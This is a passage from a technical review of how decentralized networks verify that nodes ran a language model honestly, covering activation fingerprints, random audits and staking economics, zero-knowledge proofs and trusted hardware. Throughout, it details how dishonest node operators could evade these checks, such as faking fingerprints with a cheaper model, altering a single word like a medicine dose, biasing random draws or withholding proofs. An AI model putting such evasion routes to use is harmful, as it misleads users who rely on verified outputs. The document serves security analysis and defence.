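| Fault | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 100 tokens | Not detected |
| Model stored in 4 bits | 1,000 tokens | 4 tokens |
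| Keys and values stored in 8 bits | 10,000 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Not detected | Not detected |

The headline figures for 4-bit models are lower, at 300 tokens for Token-DiFR and 2 tokens for Activation-DiFR, because they don't limit false alarms. With the limit, those batch sizes score 0.977 and 0.985. Activation-DiFR doesn't detect a wrong seed or temperature because these affect only which token the node picks next, not the activations for a given text.

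Token-DiFR did better on the two smaller models, where a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault almost perfectly. It could also detect the temperature change on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the checker used the same hardware and software as the node, but matching them would be hard in a network of strangers. One honest setup that ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with different serving software diverged about as much as a node with 8-bit keys and values. Karvonen and colleagues left this setup out of their main results. An open network would have to ban such software or tolerate more error from every node.

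They also tried Token-DiFR on five commercial services that offer Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the sampling noise, so they didn't need to control the seed. Two services behaved roughly as advertised. The other three diverged more, but at least two of those used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score shows that a node is doing something different, which may have nothing to do with cheating. The zero-temperature test is also easy to evade, because a dishonest service could run the proper model only for requests at that temperature.

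### The checker needs the whole model

All three methods require someone to run the full model. *VeriLLM* (2025) objects that TOPLOC depends on a trusted third party to do this, which brings back the central authority that an open network was supposed to avoid. The third party also sees the user's prompt and the model's reply. None of the methods works on a model with secret parameters unless the model's owner does the checking.

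Checking can require a lot of GPU memory. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a TOPLOC checker running a 13-billion-parameter model used 71 gigabytes. The software may have reserved much of that without needing it, since the parameters take up only about 26 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Even so, 26 gigabytes is more than most gaming cards have.

This objection is probably weaker than it looks, because a checker doesn't have to hold the whole model on its GPU at once. It can load a few layers, run the entire text through them, and then load the next few. Generating text this way means reloading the whole model for every token, but a checker has to load it only once per reply. Swapping layers limits BLOOM to 0.18 tokens per second, so one pass takes at least 5.6 seconds. At the speed Borzunov and colleagues measured, Petals would need about ten minutes to generate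 a 500-token reply. A user with one GPU and plenty of ordinary memory could therefore check replies at home, at least occasionally, without trusting anyone else. None of the tests described here included this, and the memory would still be expensive, since BLOOM takes 176 gigabytes even at 8 bits per parameter.

### What the last layer can miss

TOPLOC checks only the last layer, so a node might be able to tamper with earlier layers undetected. Baser and colleagues argue that it misses several attacks of this kind, including noise in early layers, small edits to the model's parameters, and prompts with a name or an adjective swapped. In their tests, TOPLOC detected 82.59% of attacks, compared with 96.02% for their own scheme, which uses cryptographic commitments to check selected layers throughout the model. The two schemes did about equally well on the attacks that TOPLOC's developers had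 designed, but Baser and colleagues' scheme did 12% better against added noise and 48% better against altered prompts.

These figures come from Baser and colleagues, who developed a rival scheme, and one of them is hard to explain. They report that a method that sends the complete last-layer activations detected 0% of attacks, even though those activations contain everything that TOPLOC samples. Elsewhere, they describe the same method as a high-accuracy upper bound. The size of TOPLOC's disadvantage is uncertain until someone repeats the tests.

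The last layer's output depends on every earlier layer, and the model uses nothing else to score the next token, so tampering that changes the reply must also change that output. The basic objection is therefore only partly right, but a fingerprint may still miss the change. TOPLOC keeps 128 numbers for every 32 tokens, an average of four per token, and some tokens may have none. It could easily miss a change that affects one token or only the smaller numbers. Activation-DiFR should do better because every number contributes to its totals, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't test it on subtle prompt changes.

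The last layer also can't show where in a chain an error began. Prime Intellect's *synthetic 2* describes a second version of TOPLOC that replays the proofs stage by stage to find the faulty node. Prime Intellect used this version in a project that more than 1,250 GPUs joined within three days.

### Cheap substitutes and deliberate lies

Most of these tests involve a node that always runs the wrong model or the wrong settings. That describes a lazy node fairly well, but even a lazy node could get around the fingerprints by writing the reply with a small model and then running the finished text once through the correct model to get the fingerprint. If the small model needs a tenth as much computation as the correct one, and prefill needs a quarter as much as decoding, the node does only 35% of the computation an honest node would. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a node with a degraded model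 would save nothing, because it would still have to run the correct one to produce valid fingerprints, but their own figures for prefill suggest that it could save work this way.

A matching fingerprint proves that the model could have processed a text, but not that the model wrote it, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. A saboteur can therefore pass the check with a false answer. Suppose a user asks for the dose of a medicine and the correct answer is 5 milligrams. The saboteur writes "50 milligrams", runs that text through the correct model and sends the resulting fingerprint. The checker runs the same text through the same model and gets a match.

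Token-DiFR closes much of this gap because it checks whether each token is the one the model should have picked. A smaller model's reply would diverge often enough to stand out over a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a simple disguise, adjusting the temperature of quantized models so that their tokens looked, on average, as likely as the correct model's. This fooled a checker that measured only token likelihood, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantization.

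A saboteur may need to change only one word, which is much harder to catch. The rarest fault in these tests affected 1% of tokens, for which the node picked at random from the model's top candidates. When it picked from only two candidates, the usual average failed to detect the fault on Qwen3-30B-A3B. An average that gave more weight to extreme values did detect it, but needed 10,000 tokens, which would include about 100 random picks.

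The checker could look at the largest divergence in a reply instead of the average, but honest nodes sometimes produce large ones too. Serving programs usually rule out unlikely tokens before picking one, and rounding can move a token across the cut-off. In the honest Llama tests, the checker had ruled out about 4 in 10,000 of the node's tokens. A checker that rejected every reply containing such a token would reject roughly one in six honest 500-token replies. A better score might distinguish a borderline word from an absurd one, but a saboteur can look for a place where the harmful word is almost as likely as the right one.

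Fingerprints are more useful against saboteurs in a split model like Petals. There, the client picks each token from the last node's rows, so it can make the fingerprint from those rows instead of relying on a node for it. If any node falsifies an activation and the error carries through to the end of the chain, the client's rows will differ from what the checker computes for the same text. The saboteur can't hide this by sending a different fingerprint, so it has to keep its changes small enough to pass as rounding.

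## The case for making cheating unprofitable

A network that pays its nodes can use any of these checks more sparingly. It doesn't have to catch every false result if cheating costs an operator more, on average, than it saves. An operator who only wants money should then do the work honestly, and the network can leave nearly all replies unchecked.

Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, worked out an early version of this argument for language models. A user sends a request to a random node. With a small probability *p*, a second random node has to answer the same request. If the answers differ, the rest of the network votes on who was at fault, and the guilty node pays a penalty. Honesty is the most profitable choice if

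*p* > *C* / ((1 − *a*)(*R* + *S*))

Here *C* is the cost of running the model, *R* the payment, *S* the penalty, and *a* the share of nodes that the cheat controls. If *C* is 1 cent, *R* is 2 cents, *S* is 98 cents and *a* is 10%, repeating 1.1% of requests is enough to make cheating unprofitable. If the cheat controls half the network, the figure rises only to 2%, because half of the repeats still go to nodes outside its control. However, the scheme requires honest answers to match exactly, so every node has to use special arithmetic that removes rounding differences.

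### Unpaid earnings as a deposit

Many such schemes use staking, in which a node locks up money that it can lose for cheating. This keeps out people who own a GPU but have no spare capital. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a network, the Open Inference Market, that holds back each payment for a period such as seven days and uses the money as collateral. If the network catches a node cheating, the node forfeits everything it is owed.

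When a node finishes a job, the node and the program that assigned the job both sign a receipt, which contains a hash of the reply. The receipt goes into a public log before a public random number is released. A fixed calculation on that number and the receipt then decides whether the job gets an audit, a spot check that can lead to a penalty. The node can't predict which jobs will be audited, so it can't do only those jobs properly. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the network's operator can't secretly exempt nodes it favors.

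Suppose a node gains *g* by cheating on one job. The network audits the job with probability *p*, an audit detects cheating with probability *d*, and the node then forfeits pending earnings of *E*. Its expected loss is *p* × *d* × *E*, so cheating doesn't pay if

*p* × *d* × *E* ≥ *g*

If this holds for every job, no pattern of cheating pays either. The expected profit from a pattern is the sum of the expected profits from its false results, and none of those is positive.

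Lin and Zhang set *g* equal to one full payment. If a node can profit from honest work, it spends less on a job than it is paid, so cheating should save it less than one payment. Some nodes may not be able to profit honestly. BeeNet, a small live network that Lin and Zhang present as an early example, pays owners about 5.6 cents per million tokens. They estimate that a 350-watt card serving one request at a time would use 7.8 cents of electricity to produce those tokens, so its owner could save more than the payment by cheating. Serving many requests at once cuts the electricity cost to between 0.5 and 1.9 cents, so one full payment is a safe value of *g* for busy nodes.

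### Why busy nodes need no extra audits

A node that does *n* jobs a day has 7*n* payments pending after the first week. If an audit detects 90% of cheating, the condition becomes

*p* ≥ 1 / (0.9 × 7*n*) = 0.159 / *n*

Multiplying by *n* jobs gives 0.159 audits a day, however many jobs the node does. A busier node has more to lose, so the network can audit a smaller share of its work. Lin and Zhang double the figure for safety, to about 0.32 audits per node per day, or one every three days. That means auditing 1 job in 630 for a node that does 200 a day, and 1 in 63,000 for a node that does 20,000.

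A new node has almost no pending earnings, so the network has to audit it more often. Under the same rule, the network always audits the node's first two jobs, but has a 22% chance of auditing its tenth and a 2% chance of auditing its hundredth. A node that does 200 jobs a day is audited about 16 times before its pending earnings reach their full level. A new node also needs a deposit of about a ninth of one payment, because an audit of its first job would miss cheating 10% of the time. An operator gains nothing financially by opening many accounts, since each starts with no earnings and frequent audits.

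This argument holds only if the node values its earnings, the network operator pays them out as agreed, audit results arrive within the week, and auditors don't collude with the nodes they check. BeeNet says it runs the audits itself, so its users and GPU owners have to trust it for now.

### When honest nodes lose their pay

Audits sometimes flag honest work as false because of rounding differences. If *f* is the probability that an audit of an honest job does this, an honest node expects to lose *p* × *f* × *E* per job. At the lowest audit rate that deters cheating, *p* × *d* × *E* equals one payment, so an honest node loses, on average, a share *f*/*d* of its income.

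Suppose honest operators will tolerate losing 1%. If audits detect 90% of cheating, the false-flag rate can't exceed 0.9%. At a false-flag rate of 1%, any audit rate high enough to deter cheating takes more than 1% from honest nodes, so no audit rate works. At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, the network can choose any audit rate from the minimum needed for deterrence to nine times that minimum. A longer holding period doesn't reduce honest nodes' expected loss, because *E* rises and the required *p* falls by the same factor.

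Lin and Zhang consider this their central result, and it gives designers of checks a concrete target. In practice, that target falls from 0.9% to 0.45%, because doubling the audit rate for safety also doubles honest nodes' losses.

*VeriLLM* reports a check that detects 99.85% of attacks and wrongly flags 1.9% of honest work. If every flag led to full forfeiture, honest nodes would lose at least 1.9% of their income, nearly twice what the example allows. Appeals could reduce this loss, as could allowing the check to return no verdict in borderline cases.

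### Paying the checkers to check

Checkers can be lazy too. If almost every reply is correct, a checker that always reports "correct" without looking will almost always be right. VeriLLM is designed to make this unprofitable as well. It serves split models, and every node puts up a stake and may be either a worker or a checker. For each request:

1. A verifiable random draw picks one worker and several checkers for every stage.
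2. The worker publishes a commitment to its activations, which is a hash that prevents it from changing them later without revealing them now.
3. Once the reply is complete, each checker receives the inputs to its stage, redoes the stage in one prefill pass, and commits to its own results. Only then does it receive the worker's results for comparison.
4. Another random draw picks which numbers each checker must reveal. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, compares them with the worker's, allowing for rounding.

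A checker that skipped the work would have had to commit to made-up numbers before learning which of them it would need to show.

In the example payment rule, the worker earns 6 units if its result is accepted, and so does each checker that agrees with the majority. Checkers that disagree lose 2. A checker that makes up its numbers therefore loses 2 almost every time.

A worker whose result the checkers reject also loses 2, but it can pay 8 for a new vote by a larger group. If it wins, it gets the 8 back and earns the usual 6. If it loses, it is down 10 in total. With a probability *q* of winning, an appeal is worthwhile if

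6*q* − 10(1 − *q*) > −2

which means *q* > 1/2. If most nodes in the network are honest, honest workers should expect to win and dishonest ones to lose, so only the honest ones have a reason to appeal.

*VeriLLM* also claims to be secure with just one honest checker per request. This seems to rely on that checker sending the blockchain a cryptographic proof that the result is wrong, but the paper leaves lightweight proofs of this kind to future work. Without them, the outcome depends on votes, and the paper's payment analysis assumes an honest majority across the network.

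The paper claims that checking adds about 1% to the computation needed to generate a reply, and reports a measured figure of 0.78%. But in its breakdown of the time per request, from a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, checking comes to 3.5%. That figure is the elapsed time for checks that ran in parallel, so the total computation was probably higher. In a busy service, each full check would add roughly a quarter to the computation for the reply, as with fingerprints.

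The blockchain fees may be a bigger problem. They come to about 0.3 cents per request, while at BeeNet's prices a node earns less than 0.003 cents for a 500-token reply, so the fee would be more than a hundred times the node's pay. A network with prices that low would have to combine many checks into each transaction, which *VeriLLM* suggests as future work.

### Penalties that shrink

Most staking schemes take only part of a node's stake for each offence. *EigenAI* (2026), for example, describes a network in which a committee redoes disputed work and can cut the operator's stake if two-thirds of its members agree. The paper argues that cheating loses money at any reasonable rate of challenges.

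Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, object that such arguments consider one job at a time. (Restaking means using money already staked on a blockchain to back other services.) Suppose a node has a stake of 1,000, the network audits 1% of jobs, and each detected offence costs 20% of the remaining stake. The expected penalty for cheating on a job is 1% of 200, or 2. If cheating saves 2, the node breaks even. After one penalty, its stake is 800 and the expected penalty is 1.6. After five, its stake is about 328 and the expected penalty is about 0.66, but cheating still saves 2 each time.

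In this example, if the node has a 95% chance of staying from one day to the next, the stake has to be 3.8% larger than the one-job calculation gives. The extra amount grows without limit as that chance approaches 100%. Shang and colleagues estimate that cheating would add 5.4% to 8.2% to an operator's income in EigenAI and 2.6% to 3.9% in VeriLLM.

The general point is sound, but these percentages are probably too high because they are based on stakes that only just satisfy the one-job condition. Shang and colleagues' table suggests that a stake of about 130 times the payment for a job is enough with 1% audits and 20% penalties, but they estimate that real stakes are 1,000 to 10,000 times the payment. They also model deployed networks as auditing at most 1% of jobs, although VeriLLM assigns checkers to every request.

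In simulations by Shang and colleagues, taking a cheater's whole stake made every cheating strategy they tried lose heavily, but a single false accusation would also cost an honest node everything it had staked. The Open Inference Market also takes everything a node has at stake, though that may be only a week's pay.

Shang and colleagues propose a compromise in which the network audits suspicious nodes more often, takes a larger share of the stake from nodes with a bad record, and keeps stakes locked for a time after a node asks to leave. In simulations with a base penalty of 20%, cheating and then leaving lost money on average, but the best steady cheating strategy still gained 2.9%. Raising the base penalty to 30% removed that gain.

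### A saboteur who doesn't want the money

All these calculations assume that a cheating node gains only what it saves on computing, or at most a normal payment. Lin and Zhang acknowledge that the gain could be larger if the node profits in other ways, such as selling users' prompts. A saboteur's gain is the value it places on the damage.

Consider a node in the Open Inference Market that does 200 jobs a day. It has 1,400 payments pending, and the network audits 1 job in 630. The expected cost of returning one false result is

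1/630 × 0.9 × 1,400 = 2 payments

The cost is the same for a node that does 20,000 jobs a day, because the audit rate falls as the pending earnings rise. Anyone willing to give up more than two payments to spoil a reply has no financial reason to hold back. If a saboteur values each spoiled job at 1,000 payments, deterring it requires

*p* ≥ 1,000 / (0.9 × 1,400) = 79%

And if it values the damage at more than 1,260 payments, even auditing every job won't deter it.

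At BeeNet's prices, 1,000 payments for 500-token replies come to less than 3 cents and the node's entire pending earnings to about 4 cents, amounts that almost anyone with a reason to sabotage a reply would pay.

Auditing 79% of jobs would also badly hurt honest nodes. With a false-flag rate of 0.1%, an honest node doing 200 jobs a day would lose its pending earnings about every six days. Because payments take seven days to clear, it would collect only about a third of its pay.

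The network could keep the low audit rate and demand a large deposit. The deposit would have to be about 700 times what the damage is worth to the attacker, so deterring someone who would pay $10 to spoil a reply would take $7,000. A deposit that large would exclude the people Lin and Zhang most want to include, who have one GPU and no capital.

Watching for suspicious behaviour helps little against rare sabotage. Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers only nodes that cheat at or above a chosen rate, 10% in their suggested settings. A saboteur that falsifies one reply in a thousand is well below that rate.

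Penalties also let saboteurs do harm by getting honest nodes punished. In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) study networks in which some nodes score others' replies from 0 to 10 and the scores determine everyone's pay. A malicious judge can mark down good work. If three honest judges give a reply 8, 8 and 9 and two malicious ones give it 0, the average is 5 but the median is still 8. Tian and colleagues find that medians and similar measures resist such attacks better than averages do, though they fail once most of the judges are malicious.

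### What forfeiture still adds

Forfeiture and exclusion do hinder sabotage, especially by someone who wants to spoil many replies. In the example above, a saboteur that falsifies everything returns an average of about 700 false results before an audit exposes it. It then has to start again as a newcomer, whereas without penalties it could carry on. It faces an audit on each of its first two jobs and has to do about a week of honest work to get back to the lowest audit rate.

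Assigning requests to nodes at random makes it harder to target a particular user. A saboteur with 1% of the nodes would receive about 1% of that user's requests, so to reach the user reliably it would need to run many nodes and serve most requests honestly. But the network pays it for the honest work, so a patient saboteur may be able to cover its costs while it waits.

Forfeited money can also compensate victims. Under Zhang and Wang's rules, a user who exposes a dishonest node gets the fee back plus a third of the penalty. This is a reasonable remedy for a poor translation, but not for a wrong dose of medicine that someone has already taken. When a wrong reply could do that kind of harm, the client would do better to check every reply before using it.

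## The case for cryptographic proof and sealed hardware

A client normally needs a second, trusted machine that holds the model to check a reply before using it. A cryptographic proof removes that need because the node itself supplies evidence that its arithmetic was right, which the client can check on an ordinary processor without a copy of the model. Sealed hardware serves the same purpose, but the chip's manufacturer vouches for the program that the chip ran.

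### What a proof guarantees

*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists three properties of a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means an honest node can convince an honest client of a true statement. Soundness means a dishonest node can't convince the client of a false one, except with negligible probability. Zero-knowledge means the client learns only that the statement is true. Many systems also make their proofs succinct, meaning short and quick to check.

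Soundness is the property that stops sabotage, whether the change is small or large. A saboteur that turns "5 milligrams" into "50 milligrams" would have to prove the false claim that the model produced "50 milligrams". Zero-knowledge mainly protects secret weights (the model's parameters), so a network serving an openly published model can do without it.

### Turning a model into equations

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the products. A method called sumcheck lets a node prove that such a sum is correct without the client redoing it. The node first sends a commitment to the numbers, so it can't change them later.

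Suppose the numbers are 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the node claims they add up to 10. The formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 + *x* − 2*y* gives these four numbers when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

1. The node adds the formula's values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and sends the result, *g*(*x*) = 4 + 2*x*. The client checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 4 + 6 = 10.
2. The client picks a random *x*, say 5, which gives *g*(5) = 14. The node sends *h*(*y*) = *f*(5, *y*) = 8 − 2*y*, and the client checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 8 + 6 = 14.
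3. The client picks a random *y*, say 3, which gives *h*(3) = 2. The node reveals *f*(5, 3) with a short proof that the value fits its commitment. It is also 2, so the client accepts.

If the node claims 11, it has to send a false *g*, such as 4 + 3*x*. At *x* = 5 that gives 19 instead of 14, so the node has to defend a second false total, and then a value of *f*(5, 3) that contradicts its commitment. It avoids detection only if the client happens to pick a point where a false line crosses the true one. This is very unlikely, because two different lines cross at most once and real systems pick from an enormous range of numbers.

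Each extra round of sumcheck doubles the number of values the client can check. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) applies sumcheck to the large multiplications inside a language model. Applying a 14,336-by-14,336 grid of BLOOM's weights to 2,048 tokens takes about 420 billion multiplications, but by the paper's formula the client would need only 39 rounds.

Some steps in a layer aren't sums of products. For these, the node and the client agree on a table of inputs and outputs, and the node proves that every pair it used is in the table. Suppose the table has entries 1, 2 and 3, and the node used entry 2 twice and entry 3 once. Then for any *X*,

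1/(*X* + 2) + 1/(*X* + 2) + 1/(*X* + 3) = 0/(*X* + 1) + 2/(*X* + 2) + 1/(*X* + 3)

The left side has a term for each use, and the right side has a term for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times that entry was used. If the node used a pair that isn't in the table, the left side would have a term that no counts on the right could match. The client only has to test the equation at one random *X*.

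A table covering every possible input would be far too big, so Sun and colleagues split large inputs into digits. For example, the attention mechanism uses exponentials, and *e*⁻²³ equals *e*⁻²⁰ × *e*⁻³, so two tables of ten entries can cover a hundred inputs.

The node can derive the random numbers by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so the client doesn't have to be online to pick them, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

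### Which weights, and which arithmetic

The statement being proved has to specify the model's weights. Otherwise, the proof would show only that some model turns the prompt into the reply, and a node could save compute by running a small model and proving that run correctly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a single hash of all the weights, which anyone can recompute from a public copy of the model. Once someone has confirmed that the hash belongs to the advertised model, clients need only the hash.

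*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer's computation separately. Every proof refers to a published hash of the weights and to codes for the layer's input and output, and each layer's output code must equal the next layer's input code. Nodes in a Petals-style chain could presumably connect their proofs in the same way, with each node proving its own stage, but Wang tested the method on a single computer.

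Honest machines round differently, so a proof of exact correctness requires everyone to agree on the arithmetic in advance. Sable replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and allows only one result for each rounding step. It also makes the random choice of each token reproducible, using a seed that depends on a number from the client. Two honest machines then always agree, so the check needs no error tolerance that a saboteur could exploit.

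The whole numbers must also stay within limits, because proofs use remainders after division by a prime. If the prime is 7, for instance, 5 and 12 leave the same remainder, so without a limit a node could claim either as the answer to 3 × 4. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and Solberg proves that no step in the computation exceeds it.

Converting a model to whole-number arithmetic changes its behaviour. On ordinary text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same top token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. But two newer Qwen models lost at most 1.7 points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so the replies often differ without being much worse. A node has to serve the whole-number version from the start, because a proof about that version doesn't verify an earlier floating-point run.

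### The cost of proving everything

Generating a proof usually takes 1,000 times the original computation or more, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). Systems built for language models have reduced this considerably.

Sun and colleagues (2024) reported that their system, zkLLM, proved an inference by a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and took 1 to 3 seconds to check. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) object that zkLLM covers only particular components of the model, such as the attention weights. They describe their own system as the first to efficiently prove every token of a reply. It certifies the finished text instead of encoding the whole generation process in the proof, and checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

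Two newer systems handle larger models, though the accounts of them are second-hand. Solberg describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the model's weights. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable produces proofs of 4 to 8 megabytes that take under a second to check, but these figures are the developer's own early results.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per minute |
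|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | about 2,700 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 3,200 to 4,600 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | about 6,700 |

These speeds were measured on different hardware, and the proofs check different amounts of the work. DeepProve reaches 1,855 tokens a minute when several machines share the work. FlashProve's speed is based on all the tokens in a 1,024-token window, but by default its proof checks the choice of only the next token after the window. A stricter option covers every token in a reply but accepts some that weren't the model's top choice. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token.

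Even with these gains, Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to compute it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times a single pass over the text. A network that used Sable for every reply would therefore need more than 40 times as many GPUs as one with no verification. Voting among three nodes needs three times as many, and having a checker rerun every reply needs perhaps a quarter more than the unverified network.

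The node doing the work has to pay for the proof, which Solberg estimates at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request at public GPU prices. At BeeNet's rates, a node would earn about 0.02 cents for that many tokens, though BeeNet's nodes may be running smaller models. Sable's prover also needs a workstation GPU and up to 188 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which rules out most home computers unless each node proves only a small stage.

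The client does less of the work, but its share is not trivial. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. A hospital checking a dose might accept that delay, though someone translating a menu wouldn't.

### Proving only some of the layers

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reduces the work of proving a computation by dividing it into chunks and proving only a few. The node runs the model and commits to the activations at every boundary between chunks. A random draw then selects which chunks the node must prove. The node also always proves the first and last chunks, which connect the computation to the prompt and the reply. If the node changes the reply after making the proof, the last chunk no longer matches it.

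On TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 seconds for all 47. Lim and Yong also completed one run of Llama 2 70B, proving 5 of 163 chunks in 21 minutes on a computer with 2 terabytes of memory. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and didn't require the model's weights. But the run was limited to eight tokens of text, and their breakdown implies that computing the whole-number model took roughly 13 hours.

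The 70B run also left most of the computation unproved. Apart from the two fixed chunks, the draw picked three of the remaining 161. If one of these is false, the chance of proving it is

3/161 = 1.9%

Proving only a random sample of chunks favors a saboteur who falsifies one activation and computes everything else honestly. Later chunks are computed correctly from the altered numbers, so only the chunk with the change is false. Lim and Yong caution that an attacker may not be able to produce every false answer this way. An attacker who can do so has a 98% chance of escaping detection. Drawing 20 chunks would raise the chance of detection to 12%, and proving all of them would ensure that the false chunk is checked.

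The node also mustn't control the draw. If it derives the draw from its own commitments, it can adjust a false activation slightly and try again until the draw misses the false part. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds in a test with GPT-2. With the 70B settings, a saboteur would need an average of 1.02 attempts. The network should therefore record the commitments before it releases a random number from outside, the same order used in the Open Inference Market's random audits.

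Combining requests reduces proving time. Lim and Yong proved twelve short TinyLlama requests together in 182 seconds, while separate proofs would have taken about 1,188 seconds. However, all twelve depend on the same random draw, so one lucky draw can let a saboteur escape detection on all of them.

Song's FlashProve-Next checks random samples of an ordinary floating-point run, so nodes don't have to serve a whole-number version of the model. The node commits to the inputs and outputs of each piece of the computation, and the proof recalculates randomly chosen pieces from their committed inputs. Each piece has its own rounding tolerance, and errors don't build up from one piece to the next. Song found no false rejections among about 1.85 million matrix-multiplication blocks from five models.

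FlashProve-Next guarantees only that the incorrect share of the computation, weighted by the compute each part takes, is below a threshold *σ*. A separate threshold limits the share of tokens that break the sampling rule. Both thresholds are 50% by default, so a node can skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass.

The threshold has a large effect on the cost. If a share *σ* is false, the chance that *k* random samples all miss it is

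(1 − *σ*)ᵏ

Song allows for a node that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts to get a false proof accepted, so each attempt must have only about a 2⁻¹⁰⁵ chance of success. With the threshold *σ* at 50%, that takes 105 samples. The system takes three such sets, or 315 samples in total. Lowering *σ* to 10% raises the total to 2,073 and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

The default makes sense for catching a provider that swaps in a cheaper model, since nearly every piece would be wrong. It gives almost no protection against a saboteur. Song excludes small changes to the output from the system's goals. One altered word in a 500-token reply is 0.2% of the tokens, so catching it would in effect mean checking all of them.

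The prototype also still needs a lot of computation. Proving a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, in a weaker setting with 153 samples.

### TensorCommitments and other light checks

TensorCommitments checks samples of the calculation instead of proving all of it. The node treats its activations as values of a polynomial in several variables and sends the client a short commitment to that polynomial. The client picks some layers and asks for a few of their activations, along with the inputs that produced them. The node reveals these with short proofs that they match the commitment. The client recomputes each activation from its inputs and the model's weights and checks that the results agree, allowing for small rounding differences.

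Using several variables keeps the overhead low. Baser and colleagues found that fitting a polynomial to 4,096 values took 4.1 seconds with one variable and 0.125 seconds with two. For a 10-second run of Llama 2 13B, the whole procedure added 98.6 milliseconds for the node, less than 1% of the run time. The client's check took 12 milliseconds and needed no GPU. However, the method requires a trusted party to generate some numbers at the start and keep them secret, because anyone who knew them could forge the proofs.

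Checking the layers that most affect the output is efficient, but a saboteur who knows the choice can attack a different layer. Baser and colleagues therefore sometimes pick layers at random instead. If the client checks a layer with probability *p*, and a share *ρ* of that layer's numbers is wrong, the chance that *k* samples expose the error is at least

*p* × (1 − (1 − *ρ*)ᵏ)

Suppose a saboteur alters one layer's results for one token in 500 (*ρ* = 0.2%). If the client checks that layer half the time and samples 100 numbers, it has about a 9% chance of noticing. The test of the layer-selection method used much broader attacks, which altered half the model's layers at once.

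Anchuri and colleagues propose a similar check that follows a path backwards through the model. The client picks one number in the output, recomputes it from its inputs, then picks one of those inputs and repeats until it reaches the prompt. They first considered testing isolated numbers, but false runs often differed from true ones only in later layers, so a false run could easily pass a check in an early layer. Generating the evidence takes milliseconds instead of minutes. Their formal guarantee covers only a node that swaps in a model that behaves substantially differently. A saboteur that changes one layer for one token could go undetected if the path doesn't pass through the change.

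### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a processor where a program can run without the machine's owner being able to read or change it. The client can verify what is running there through remote attestation. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key built in by the manufacturer. The client checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the one it expects. If both checks pass, the client encrypts the prompt so that only the protected program can read it.

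Server processors from Intel and AMD can do this, and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can too, from the H100 onwards. Gaming cards generally can't, so a network that required TEEs would exclude most of the volunteers that Petals was designed for. Song points out that GPU attestation also doesn't cover two other kinds of AI chip, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

For operators who have it, sealed hardware is much more practical than proving every reply, because the node runs the model once, in ordinary floating point, and computes no lengthy proof. A TEE can also keep a spy from reading the prompt, whereas NanoZK, for example, hides the weights from the client but leaves the prompt readable to the node. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents sealed hardware as a way to protect both the model's weights and users' data.

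The client has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from measurements such as timing or power use. Someone with physical access to a machine can defeat these protections, and in a network of strangers each node's owner has that access.

### Nodes that don't answer

A proof removes the need to trust a node's arithmetic, but neither proofs nor TEEs can make the node reply. Wang leaves denial of service outside NanoZK's scope. Lim and Yong acknowledge that a node may see which chunks it has to prove and then refuse. If the network treats this as an ordinary lost connection, a saboteur can stop replying whenever the draw selects a chunk it tampered with, then try again on another request. Penalising silence would also penalise honest nodes that crash.

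Refusing to send a proof takes a saboteur almost no effort, whereas an honest node has to do all the extra computing. With Sable, a client might wait a minute and a half for the proof of a long reply before finding out that it isn't coming. A short deadline would limit the wait but exclude honest nodes with slower cards. Showing the reply before the proof arrives would avoid the delay, but the user might act on a false answer.

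Even so, a client that insists on full proofs turns most sabotage into a problem of availability. Petals can replace a silent node during a session, but current proof systems are too slow to prove every stage's output before the next stage uses it. The client would have to wait for the finished reply, then start again if the proof failed or never came. If 10% of nodes are saboteurs and the client picks a new random chain each time, it needs 1.7 attempts on average with five stages and about ten with 22. A separate proof for each stage would let the client keep the nodes that had proved their work and replace only the others.

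## Whether a small tolerated error is harmless, and whether the guilty node can be named

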